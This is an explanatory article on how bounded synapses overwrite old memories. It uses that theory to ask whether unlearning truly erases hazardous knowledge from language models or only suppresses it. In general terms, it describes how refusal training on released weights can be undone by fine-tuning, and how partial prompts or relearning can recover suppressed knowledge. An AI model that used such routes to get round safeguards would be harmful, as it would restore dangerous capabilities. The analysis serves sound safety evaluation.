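# Palimpsest forgetting in bounded synapses, and whether fine-tuning erases hazardous knowledge from neural networks

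## What do erasing, overwriting and hiding mean for a network's memory?

Palimpsest forgetting is the loss of older memories from a network because newer ones are stored in the same connections, each of which has only a limited range of strengths. Theorists developed the idea in the 1980s for models of biological memory. A similar question now arises for artificial networks when developers train a finished language model further to stop it giving out dangerous information. They need to know whether the information has left the network or is still there, hidden by the new training.

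### Synapses, weights and where a memory sits

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, affect each other through small junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength determines how much one neuron affects the next, and learning changes that strength. An artificial neural network roughly copies this arrangement in software, using a number called a weight to set how strongly one unit affects another.

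Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, explains training with the smallest possible case, a single output unit that has to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each input unit $i$ carries a piece of the image, $x_i$. The output unit adds up $w_i x_i$ over all the inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Whenever it gets a digit wrong, every weight moves a little:

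$$w_i \to w_i + \alpha\, y\, x_i$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ if the unit should have been on and $-1$ if it should have been off, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and together with the threshold they contain everything the network has retained about odd and even.

No single weight holds the fact that 3 is odd. An image of a 3 moves every weight whose input was active, and an image of a 7 moves many of the same ones. The Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory from 1982, makes the sharing explicit. To store $p$ patterns of activity in $n$ units, it sets the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

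$$W_{ij} = \frac{s_i^{(1)} s_j^{(1)} + s_i^{(2)} s_j^{(2)} + \dots + s_i^{(p)} s_j^{(p)}}{n}$$

where $s_i^{(k)}$ is $+1$ if unit $i$ is on in pattern number $k$ and $-1$ if it is off. Every pattern contributes to every connection, and every connection is a sum over all the patterns. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, use the word "engram" for the full set of changes that one memory makes; "memory trace" means much the same. Removing a memory cleanly would mean subtracting its share from all the connections at once, and for that you have to know what its share was.

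The Hopfield sum can keep growing as long as patterns keep arriving, but a real synapse's strength has a minimum and a maximum. Its precision is also limited, meaning that it can take only so many distinct values between them. Fusi puts the number at no more than 26, but Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), who made the original measurement in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found that it was at least 26. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and looked for places where the same outgoing fibre meets the same receiving branch twice. The two synapses in each pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size, while sizes across the whole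 sample varied by a factor of 60. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer is to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, and about 23 at a stricter 76%.

The sample was small (17 pairs, some of them from two other animals), and strength was inferred from size throughout. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a different method and found 24 sizes (standard error 5.4), or between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates only 4 to 10 states. The true number is unsettled, but all these estimates are far below the roughly four billion values a 32-bit number can take.

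Fusi recounts an early 1990s project, led by D. Amit, to build an associative memory into an electronic chip. Because the synapses had coarse strengths, new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing.

### The scraped parchment

The word "palimpsest" comes from the Greek for "scraped again". Parchment was expensive and tough, so scribes would scrape the ink off old books and write on the skin again. The Archimedes Palimpsest Project's *About the Archimedes Palimpsest* describes the most famous example, a Greek prayer book completed by April 1229, probably in Jerusalem. Its makers took apart seven older books, including a tenth-century copy of at least seven treatises by Archimedes. They scraped the leaves, turned them ninety degrees and wrote prayers across them. Readers today see the prayers, with a few faint letters running at right angles to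 them.

The older text was still there, though. According to the Archimedes Palimpsest Project, imaging specialists photographed the pages at many wavelengths of light and used software to separate the Archimedes ink from the parchment below it and the prayers above. The project knows of no other source for two of the treatises, the *Method* and the *Stomachion*.

Historians prize the Archimedes manuscript because its older text is still legible, but memory theorists borrowed the word "palimpsest" for nearly the opposite reason. Jean-Pierre Nadal and three colleagues put "memory palimpsests" in the title of a 1986 paper, and Brunel and Nadal (1997), in *Modeling Memory*, described such models as ones where new memories erase old ones. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) similarly defines the palimpsest property of bounded synapses as storing new memories and overwriting old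 ones in the process. Lepre (2026) writes in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* that in a bounded network "only the most recent traces are legible".

The old writing on a reused parchment may or may not survive. Scribes of the later Middle Ages often scraped parchment with powdered pumice, which removed the old writing for good. So calling a network a palimpsest leaves open whether its older memories can still be recovered.

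### What developers do to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Large models have billions of weights but no separate store of facts. Unless a model is connected to a search tool, whatever it can reproduce about a subject such as chemistry comes from its weights and the prompt.

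Training sets those weights, starting from random values and using a very large amount of text. At each point in the text, a program compares the predicted next token with the real one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The perceptron's correction for odd and even digits is the same idea on a very small scale. Nobody deliberately enters facts into the weights; they end up there because they help with prediction.

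Fine-tuning is more of the same, starting from the finished model and using a much smaller, chosen set of data. It is how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and how they train it to decline certain requests. It can also do damage. A network trained on something new may sharply lose an earlier skill, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. (Zenke and Laborieux warn that in the Hopfield literature the same phrase means something else, the sudden collapse of *all* memories once the network is overfull.)

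Quantisation means rounding the weights to a small set of allowed values, usually so that the model uses less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, which is similar to the estimates for a synapse. The resemblance may be misleading, because developers often quantise a model only after training. When they do train with coarse weights, they commonly also keep a more precise copy, called the master weights, in which small changes can add up.

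Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), state the aim as a formula. Let $p^*$ be the output probabilities of an ideal model, retrained from the start without the unwanted data, and $p_u$ those of the unlearned model. The task is then to find

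$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of outputs that the chosen method can reach. The unwanted data form the forget set. A retain set stands for everything on which the model should perform as well as before. Real retraining would give $p^*$ exactly, but at about the price of the original training, so developers look for shortcuts, many of which are a form of fine-tuning.

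### Why refusal is not enough once the weights are public

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons. A language model can learn it from its training text, just as it learns other knowledge.

A developer that offers its model as an online service keeps the weights on its own machines. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, close abusers' accounts, and fix gaps in these protections when they are found. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters, fine-tune it, and share copies that the developer cannot recall. Refusal then offers little protection, because fine-tuning produced it and the downloader can change the weights it depends on.

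Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppressing it at the output, whereas data-protection law may require removing it. Suppression seems sufficient for a hosted model but not for released weights, because the people one worries about are those who would take the trouble to undo it. Removal would not stop a determined person from teaching the model the same material again, but they would lose the head start that suppressed knowledge gives them.

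### Accessible, suppressed, erased

Knowledge is *accessible* if the model shows it in reply to ordinary questions. It is *suppressed* if ordinary questions no longer bring it out but someone who has the weights can still recover it by using an unusual prompt, inspecting the network's internal activity or retraining the network a little. It is *erased* if the weights are no more help in recovering it than those of a model that never had it but has the same design and was trained on the same data minus the forget set.

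That last definition needs the comparison because a capable model can learn almost anything from enough text, and can guess some of it from related facts. A standard requiring that nothing ever come back would fail even a model that had never been trained on the material. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between removal and suppression, but they classify methods by what the designers intended. They also report growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice, which is a good reason to classify them by test results instead.

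A toy network with five weights can illustrate erasing, overwriting and hiding. Suppose its one output unit stands for the answer to a five-word question, and each word switches on one input. The network gives the answer when the weighted sum of its inputs is above 3. Training has left the weights at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the sum is 4 and the network gives the answer. A developer who wants to stop this could lower the last weight to −2 and leave the others alone, which reduces the sum to 2. Or the developer could return all five weights to 0, their values in a network never trained on the fact.

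| Network | Weights | Sum for the full question | Sum without the last word | Lessons until it answers the full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4, answers | 4, answers | 0 |
| Suppressed | 1, 1, 1, 1, −2 | 2, silent | 4, answers | 1 |
| Erased | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent | 3 |
| Never had the fact | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent | 3 |

A lesson here is one step of the perceptron rule with $\alpha = 0.25$ and the threshold held fixed. It adds 0.25 to each of the five weights, which raises the sum by 1.25. Counting lessons is a relearning test, which retrains the unlearned model on limited data and measures how much knowledge comes back and how fast. A network that needed two lessons would be an intermediate case, having lost part of the fact.

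The toy example is too easy in one respect, because its weights store only one fact. In a real network, the first four weights would also store parts of many other facts, and setting them to zero would damage those facts. Ren and colleagues make the general point that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which may harm its other abilities. A developer who also wants to protect a retain set should probably expect suppression to be easier to achieve than removal.

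A tester who can only ask questions and read answers cannot tell the suppressed network from the erased one using the full question, because neither answers it. Dropping the last word happens to distinguish them, and something similar occurs in real models. Ren and colleagues cite work by Schwarzschild and others in which an unlearned model invented an answer to a question but gave the correct one when prompted with only part of it. One successful prompt can therefore prove that knowledge is still present, but even a thousand failed prompts cannot prove that it is gone, since an untried prompt might still retrieve it.

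Testing every possible input would not settle the question either. For example, a network with two weights in a row might output $a \cdot b \cdot x$ for an input $x$. Suppose unlearning set $a$ to 0 in one network but left $b$ at 1, a remnant of the old fact, while a network that never had the fact has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both networks output 0 for every input. But ordinary training changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and that change is multiplied by $b$ again in the output. The same training step therefore moves the first network's output 100 times as far as the second's. Only a test that works on the weights can detect the difference, and it needs the second network for comparison. For a large language model, getting that second network requires the costly retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

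## Why do bounded synapses lose old memories as new ones arrive?

### A network that forgets everything at once

The Hopfield network puts no limit on the strength of its synapses, and it does not lose old memories before new ones. Each new pattern adds a term, $s_i s_j/n$, to the connection between units $i$ and $j$, regardless of which patterns came before. Theorists call this rule Hebbian, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire.

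To recall a pattern, the network starts from a rough version of it, the cue. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns on if the total is positive or off if it is negative, and the units keep updating until nothing changes. Suppose they already show pattern number 1 exactly. The input to unit $i$ is then

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\, s_j^{(1)} \approx s_i^{(1)} + \text{noise}$$

The first term, the signal, comes from pattern 1's own contribution to the synapses and pushes the unit towards its correct state. Its size is 1 whether the pattern arrived first or last. The noise comes from the other patterns. If they are unrelated to pattern 1, the noise is a sum of about $pn$ terms of size $1/n$ with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a typical total of $\sqrt{p/n}$. Each new pattern therefore slightly increases the noise for all patterns, old and new, without changing any pattern's signal.

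At 0.138 patterns per unit, the noise has a typical size of 0.37, which by itself puts fewer than one unit in 200 in the wrong state. But each wrong unit adds error to the input of all the others. *Solvable models of working memories* (Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse, 1986) gives an overlap of 0.97 between the recalled pattern and the original at this load, which means the errors settle at about 1.5% of the units. Above this load the errors no longer settle, and recall fails for every pattern. For example, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns, but storing a few more makes all of them unrecoverable.

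### Parisi's bound

Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, changed one thing, which was to give synaptic strength a maximum. Each synapse takes the Hebbian step as before, but if the step would carry it beyond $A$ or $-A$, it stops there:

$$W_{ij} \to \text{the nearest value to } W_{ij} + \frac{s_i s_j}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ between } -A \text{ and } A$$

(Writing the step as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$ only changes the units of strength.) With a well-chosen bound, the network avoids the total collapse. In Parisi's simulations it could recall roughly its last $0.04n$ patterns, or 40 patterns for 1,000 units, however many had come before.

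That is less than a third of what the unbounded network holds just before it collapses. Mézard and colleagues found a similar loss of capacity in a related scheme, where every new pattern slightly shrinks the traces of all earlier ones. In their simulations, its long-run capacity was about $0.059n$ patterns. Starting from a blank network, the same scheme keeps every pattern until it has stored about $0.067n$, then begins to lose the oldest. Benna and Fusi (2017), in *Efficient Online Learning with Low Precision Synaptic Variables*, describe this as typical of palimpsest models: the steady state holds less than a fresh network can, but the network never loses all its memories at once.

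Unrelated patterns push a synapse up or down with equal probability, so its strength takes a random walk between $-A$ and $A$. If two copies of this synapse are identical except that only one received the push from a certain pattern, their strengths differ by one step. Later patterns move both copies together until one copy is at a bound and an outward push moves only the other. From then on the two copies have the same strength, so the bound has erased the pattern's effect on the synapse.

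The surviving trace of a pattern is therefore the share of synapses where this has not happened yet. Lepre, who solved Parisi's model for units that make random errors as well as for error-free ones, gives the formula. If $x$ is the number of later patterns divided by $n$, the trace as a fraction of its original size is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{8}{\pi^2}\left(e^{-\pi^2 x/8A^2} + \tfrac{1}{9}\,e^{-9\pi^2 x/8A^2} + \tfrac{1}{25}\,e^{-25\pi^2 x/8A^2} + \dots\right)$$

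With bounded synapses, the noise is the same for a pattern of any age, so old patterns are lost because their own signal fades. In the unbounded network, the signal stays constant and the noise grows until no pattern can be recalled.

A tight bound makes synapses hit their limits quickly, so traces fade fast, while a loose bound lets traces last but leaves so many old ones that they interfere with each other. Lepre finds that the memory horizon, the age of the oldest pattern the network can still recall, is longest at a bound near $A = 0.35$, where it is $0.0405n$ patterns. Beyond $A = 0.755$ the network cannot recall even the latest pattern. Random errors in the units can shorten the horizon tenfold but hardly change the best bound. Lepre expects the approximation behind these results to be imperfect when the units make few errors, but when they make none, the simulated horizons agree with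 the theory once extrapolated to very large networks.

Parisi's network needs synapses with more distinct strengths as it grows, and physical synapses may not have enough. In a network of $n$ units, each strength moves in steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$ between $-A$ and $A$, which gives about $2A\sqrt{n}$ levels. At $A = 0.35$, a network of 10,000 units needs 71 levels and a network of a million units needs 701. The 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish in rat hippocampus would be enough for only about 1,300 units, if every unit were connected to every other.

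### What the chip revealed

The problem came to light in Amit's chip project because engineers cannot keep adding finer levels to a transistor circuit as the network grows. According to Fusi, the difficulty was that new memories overwrote old ones, not that a synapse could not hold its state for a long time. Theorists in the 1980s had left out the limits on synaptic strength as a harmless simplification, which Fusi calls "a fatal flaw".

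In *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, Amit and Fusi (1994) found that a network that never stops learning is generally a palimpsest if each synapse has a fixed, finite number of stable states and the stimuli are unrelated. However, its capacity can be as low as the logarithm of the number of neurons. The only way they found to avoid this limit was to let some property of the learning process change with the size of the network. One such property is the number of levels, which Parisi's rule varies. According to *Learning Only When Necessary* (2005), the logarithmic limit applies if lasting changes to a synapse cannot be arbitrarily small.

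### The life of a trace in two-state synapses

*Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) gives a short derivation for the simplest case, a synapse that is either weak or strong. Let $N$ be the number of synapses that take part in storing a memory ($n$ is the number of units). Events that could change a given synapse occur at an average rate $r$, and each event changes it with probability $q$.

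Storing the memory changes about $qN$ synapses, so the initial signal is proportional to $qN$. A two-state synapse has no room for a second record. If a later event makes it strong, it ends up strong whether it was weak or strong before, and its earlier state is gone. The trace therefore survives only in synapses that no later event has changed. Events arrive at random, so the probability that a synapse escapes for a time $t$ is $e^{-qrt}$, and

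$$\text{signal} \approx qN e^{-qrt}$$

All the other memories leave the synapses in a random mixture of weak and strong. Their contributions partly cancel, as in the Hopfield network, so the noise grows only as the square root of the number of synapses:

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{N}$$

Dividing one by the other gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qrt}$. The memory lifetime is the time at which this ratio falls to 1, which is

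$$t_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{qr}$$

A memory's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, which is the Amit–Fusi limit. Fusi and colleagues estimate $r$ by assuming that a synapse can change when the neurons on both sides of it fire within about 50 milliseconds of each other. If each neuron fires at random twice a second, this happens about once every 5 seconds. With $q = 1$, a memory then lasts about 30 seconds in a million synapses and about a minute in a billion. Even the $10^{15}$ synapses that Fusi attributes to the whole human brain would hold it for less than a minute and a half.

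In this model, only later events weaken a memory trace. With a million synapses, the trace stays above the noise through about seven later events per synapse, however long those events take to arrive.

### Slower learning and fainter traces

An obvious remedy is to make the synapses harder to change. Lowering $q$ slows the overwriting, but it also shrinks the initial trace, so there must be a best value. Setting the derivative of $t_{\max}$ with respect to $q$ to zero gives $\ln(q\sqrt{N}) = 1$, or

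$$q = \frac{e}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad t_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{er}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The lifetime now grows with the square root of the number of synapses, which is far better than the logarithm. But the signal-to-noise ratio starts at $q\sqrt{N} = e$, and it starts there however many synapses there are. The table applies both formulas to the same rate of one event every 5 seconds.

| Synapses | Probability of change, $q$ | Signal-to-noise ratio at storage | Lifetime |
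|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 35 seconds |
| 1 million | 0.0027 | 2.7 | 31 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1 | 31,600 | 52 seconds |
| 1 billion | 0.000086 | 2.7 | 16 hours |

Researchers call this conflict the plasticity–stability trade-off. Synapses that change easily store new memories strongly but soon lose them, while synapses that resist change store them weakly but keep them longer. Fusi and colleagues consider a model with slow-changing synapses a poor account of human memory, since people's memories tend to be vivid at first and fade later. Such a model also requires evolution or development to match $q$ quite accurately to the number of synapses.

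Fainter traces are also harder to recover from imperfect cues. Fusi notes that when the signal-to-noise ratio halves, a cue must resemble the original twice as closely for the network to recover the memory. A network whose traces start at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.7 could recognise an exact repeat of something it had stored, but it might well fail with a damaged or partial version.

### More levels, and why they need balance

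Real synapses probably have more than two levels, which helps them keep old memories longer. In a synapse with two levels, a single change destroys the old record. With $m$ levels, the record survives until the synapse reaches one end of its range, and a random walk needs on the order of $m^2$ steps to cover $m$ levels. This is why extra levels can lengthen a memory's lifetime by a factor of at most $m^2$, the limit Fusi reports.

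In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) show that when synapses with $m$ levels move one level with every pattern, the square of the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of $e$ every $m^2/\pi^2$ patterns. That is about 17 patterns for 13 levels and 68 for 26. Extra levels lengthen the memory by a fixed factor, but adding synapses still lengthens it only logarithmically. Extra levels also make each new memory weaker at first, because one step is a smaller part of a wider range. Barrett and van Rossum note that, for several learning rules, the initial squared ratio multiplied by its decay time is the same for any number of levels.

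The factor of $m^2$ also depends on events strengthening and weakening synapses equally often. Otherwise the random walk drifts towards one end. Suppose there are 15 levels and five-eighths of the events push upwards. In the long run, each level holds 1.67 times as many synapses as the one below it, and the top four levels hold 87% of the synapses. Most synapses are close to a bound and hit it often, so the other levels do little to preserve old traces. Fusi and colleagues tested a 15-level model with this imbalance and with a larger imbalance, in which three-quarters of the events strengthened the synapse, and found that most of the benefit of the extra levels disappeared. They therefore regard the gain as dependent on fine-tuning the balance between strengthening and weakening.

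Barrett and van Rossum measured capacity in bits, adding up the information that a neuron's response gives about whether each pattern has been presented before. By this measure, two-state synapses can store up to about 0.11 bits each, much the same as unbounded ones, if the neuron has few enough synapses. Beyond a critical number, the neuron's total capacity grows only with the square root of the number of synapses. For patterns that activate 0.5% of the inputs, the critical number is close to the roughly 10,000 synapses on a neuron in the hippocampus, so real neurons might lose little capacity by having coarse synapses.

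This is a good argument about total storage, but it gives little reason to expect old memories to last. The two-state neuron reaches 0.11 bits per synapse by changing every synapse to fit each new pattern, so all the information it holds is about the latest one. Barrett and van Rossum themselves point out that bits may be the wrong measure for some biological purposes.

### Too weak to recall, or too weak to detect

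The lifetimes above do not describe what an animal or a working network could recall. They describe what an ideal observer could detect. This imaginary observer knows exactly which changes a memory made to the synapses, can read the present strength of each one, and checks how well the two still match. Fusi writes the match as an average over the $N$ synapses,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(t)\,\Delta w_i\right]$$

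where $\Delta w_i$ is the change that the memory made to synapse $i$, $w_i(t)$ is the strength of that synapse now, and $\mathrm{E}$ stands for averaging over all the other memories that might have been stored. No real circuit reads synapses this way, so the observer's performance is an upper limit.

A real network can recall far fewer patterns than an ideal observer could detect in its synapses. Lepre's formula implies that, at the best bound, about 54% of a pattern's original trace is still in the synapses when the pattern reaches the memory horizon. A network of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs of units. In each pair, the pattern has left an average shift of $\Lambda(x)/\sqrt{n}$, against a typical spread in strength of $A/\sqrt{3}$. Combining all the pairs gives the observer a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60 at the horizon, and the ratio falls to 1 only after about 450 later patterns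 have arrived. The observer could therefore recognise traces of more than ten times as many patterns as the 40 the network can recall.

Recall fails earlier because the network has to rebuild the pattern from a cue. Each unit receives only its own inputs, and errors in one unit disturb the rest. Older memories also need a cue closer to the stored pattern. Marinari (2019), in *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*, simulated Parisi's network and found that the range of starting states from which it settles on a pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age.

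Recall also works better when the age of the memory is known. Savin, Dayan and Lengyel, in *Two is better than one*, simulated recall from a palimpsest whose synapses had hidden states as well as visible strengths. When the recall procedure was given a pattern's age, its accuracy declined with that age until the synapses provided no information beyond the cue. Without the age, it recalled old patterns less accurately than if it had ignored the synapses, because it assumed a stronger trace than remained. Adding a second network to estimate the age reduced the errors considerably, though the total number of synapses stayed the same.

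Similarly, people can recognise many more words from a list than they can recall unprompted. Fusi describes a model by Tsodyks's group in which every word on the list has a strong trace, but recall moves from each word to the most similar one and eventually starts repeating the same cycle of words. The model predicts that a person will recall about $\sqrt{3\pi p/2}$ words from a list of $p$, or 22 out of 100, and Fusi reports that this fits the experiments accurately. Failing to recall something is therefore weak evidence that its trace is gone.

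Failure of the ideal observer is much stronger evidence, although the failure is gradual. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, an observer deciding whether a memory was ever stored would be wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fusi and colleagues chose 1 as a convention, and choosing 0.1 would have lengthened the lifetimes for $q = 1$ by only about 12 seconds. As the ratio approaches zero, the synaptic strengths become useless for deciding. The scholars who recovered the Archimedes text had faint ink to work with, but when two histories leave a synapse at the same strength, measuring that strength better can't tell them apart. A record could survive only somewhere else, such as in a hidden state.

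### What the calculation leaves out

All these results assume that memories are random and unrelated. One arbitrarily chosen memory can therefore represent them all, and the other memories partly cancel, so the noise grows only as $\sqrt{N}$.

Everyday memories are not like this, since most new experiences resemble old ones. Fusi defends the assumption by arguing that an efficient brain would use what it already knows and store only the new part, which would look more or less random. This seems reasonable as an account of good design, but the difficulty then lies in separating the new part from the old. The assumption also rules out long runs of one kind of experience followed by long runs of another, an order that can cause catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks.

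The lifetimes in the table also depend on the synapses being independent. A Hopfield network of $n$ units has about $n^2$ connections, but any two units receive nearly the same inputs, so Fusi counts only about $n$ of the connections as independent when estimating how many patterns the network can recall. A brain circuit with a billion synapses may likewise have far fewer than a billion independent ones, which would make the lifetimes in the table too long.

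Other omissions make the results too pessimistic. The derivation assumes that all memories use the same synapses. If only a small fraction $f$ of the neurons is active in each memory, and only synapses between two active neurons change, then each memory affects only a fraction $f^2$ of the synapses. With 1% of neurons active, that is one synapse in 10,000, so forgetting is about 10,000 times slower, although each memory also carries less information. Amit and Fusi showed that under these conditions even two-state synapses can store memories with optimal efficiency, as long as weakening balances strengthening.

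Finally, the calculation applies to a memory that arrives once and gets no special protection. Fusi and colleagues set aside exceptional experiences, which the brain may protect or store again later. Mézard and colleagues found that a network never forgets a pattern that returns at regular intervals among random ones, provided the interval is below a certain length. That length can be much greater than the lifetime of a pattern presented only once.

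## Can an old memory survive beneath a newer one?

An old memory cannot survive beneath a newer one in a synapse with only two states, because each change erases the synapse's previous value. To keep an older value, the synapse needs a hidden state, a stored variable that does not affect what the network does now but governs how the synapse will change later. Theorists have used hidden states both to make old strengths hard to overwrite and to restore them after a newer memory has overwritten them.

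### Strengths that become harder to reverse

In the cascade model, which Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2005, a synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength comes with a ladder of hidden levels. A synapse that has just become strong is on the top level of the strong ladder. If another event calls for strengthening, the strength stays the same and the synapse may move down a level. An event that calls for weakening switches a synapse on level $k$ with probability

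$$q_k = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

so the switch is certain on the top level, has a chance of 1/2 on the next, then 1/4, and so on down. (The chance of moving down another level shrinks in the same way, and the bottom level needs a small correction.) The weak ladder works the same way in reverse. A synapse that switches always lands on the top level of the other ladder, however deep it was.

Suppose two synapses start weak, on the top level. The first receives one strengthening event and the second receives two. Both are now equally strong, but the next weakening event is certain to make the first synapse weak again and has only an even chance of doing so to the second. Neuroscientists call a change in how easily a synapse changes "metaplasticity".

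When strengthening and weakening balance, the synapses spread evenly over the levels. Those near the top take up a new memory immediately, so its trace starts strong. Some later move down to levels where few events can switch them, and these carry the trace for much longer. Because some losses are quick and others slow, the trace decays roughly as a power of time $t$, steeply at first and then more gradually. In the simulations it fell as $t^{-3/4}$, which later papers round to $1/t$. Exponential decay takes over only when $t$ passes the timescale of the deepest level.

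For $N$ synapses with $n$ levels per ladder, and events arriving at rate $r$, Fusi and colleagues fitted the slow part of the decay with

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx \frac{12\sqrt{N}}{5n\left(1 + (rt)^{3/4}\right)}$$

Adding levels prolongs the slow decay but weakens every new trace, because fewer synapses are near the top. For a million synapses, 12 levels are just enough to keep the decay slow until the ratio reaches 1. The ratio then starts at 200, and with one event every 5 seconds the memory lasts about 1.6 hours. Simple synapses with the best switching probability managed 31 minutes, from a start of 2.7. (Fusi and colleagues mention 14 hours for a million synapses, but that estimate leaves out the constant factor in their own formula.)

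Random searches for better switching probabilities produced nothing that outlasted the cascade over the whole range from 100 to 100 million synapses. Within narrower ranges, the largest gain was about 30%.

Still, in the cascade model, a single synapse does not keep an old memory beneath a newer one. When a new memory switches a synapse, the synapse loses both its former strength and its former depth, and waiting will not bring the old strength back. Old memories last because new ones fail to switch the deep synapses, so old and new memories end up mostly in different synapses.

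### A chain that flows both ways

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, proposed a synapse in which the old strength can come back. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and the other beakers are hidden. Strengthening pours liquid into the first beaker and weakening takes some out. Liquid then flows between neighbours until their levels match:

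$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) + g_{k,k+1}\,(u_{k+1} - u_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, measured from the resting level, $C_k$ is the beaker's area, and $g_{k,k+1}$ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. The first beaker has no neighbour on its left, and the last one leaks slowly into a reservoir. Liquid can flow both ways through the tubes, so a change in strength spreads down the chain, and the hidden levels later pull the strength back towards their own values.

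Suppose a synapse is modeled as two connected beakers with no leak, a visible one with an area of 1 and a hidden one with an area of 4. The synapse counts as strong whenever the visible level is above zero. Repeated strengthening has raised both levels to 1. A new memory then removes 2 units of liquid from the visible beaker, so its level drops to −1 and the synapse counts as weak. The hidden level is still 1, so liquid flows back until both levels reach 0.6, which makes the synapse strong again. If the new memory returns and removes another 2 units, the levels settle at 0.2 and the synapse again recovers its strength. After a third removal, they settle at −0.2 and the synapse stays weak.

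Benna and Fusi simulated something similar in a larger network of beakers. They brought two synapses to about the same strength by different routes. One had been strengthened 5 times and weakened once, and its weakening lasted. The other had been strengthened 50 times and weakened twice, and its weakening soon faded.

How long a memory lasts depends on the sizes of the beakers and tubes. In a row of identical beakers, liquid spreads the way heat does along a metal bar. After time $t$ it has reached about $\sqrt{t}$ beakers, so the level left in the first beaker is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. A memory lasting a million events would need roughly a thousand beakers in every synapse. Benna and Fusi therefore merged the beakers into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which turns 31 beakers into 5. With merging alone, liquid crosses the chain too quickly and the trace falls as $1/t$. Making each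 tube half as wide as the one before restores the $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay. Each extra beaker then multiplies the longest timescale by four, so the number of beakers grows only with the logarithm of the memory's lifetime.

A bounded synapse can hardly forget more slowly than this. Its strength is a sum of all past changes, each reduced according to its age, and the variance of that sum is the sum of the squared reduction factors. With factors of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the variance is

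$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T} \approx \ln T$$

where $T$ is the longest timescale of the chain. This barely grows, so the strength fits into a modest range. With any slower power of $t$, the variance would grow as a power of $T$, and the synapse would need far more levels, as in Parisi's network. The signal-to-noise ratio of the chain is roughly $\sqrt{N/(t \ln T)}$, which falls to 1 at $t = N/\ln T$. Since $T$ has to be about as long as the lifetime itself, the lifetime grows as $N/\log N$, almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

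The table compares this with the other models, using the growth rates that Benna and Fusi report. The last two columns come from each model's fitted formulas, again assuming one event every 5 seconds, with 18 levels for the cascade and 14 variables for the chain.

| Synapse | Initial signal-to-noise ratio grows as | Lifetime grows as | Initial ratio, 1 billion synapses | Lifetime, 1 billion synapses |
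|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fast | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\log N$ | 31,600 | 52 seconds |
| Simple, slow | constant | $\sqrt{N}$ | 2.7 | 16 hours |
| Cascade | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ | 4,200 | 4 days |
| Chain | $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ | $N/\log N$ | 5,500 | 4.6 years |

(The growth rates for the cascade assume a decay of $1/t$. The figures for a billion synapses use the fitted $t^{-3/4}$, which is more favourable to it.)

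The chain's advantage comes from the flow between its fast and slow variables. Benna and Fusi show that a population of simple synapses with many different speeds can also produce a $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay, but only if most of them are slow. New traces then start much fainter, and the memory lifetime again grows only as $\sqrt{N}$.

### How many hidden states it takes

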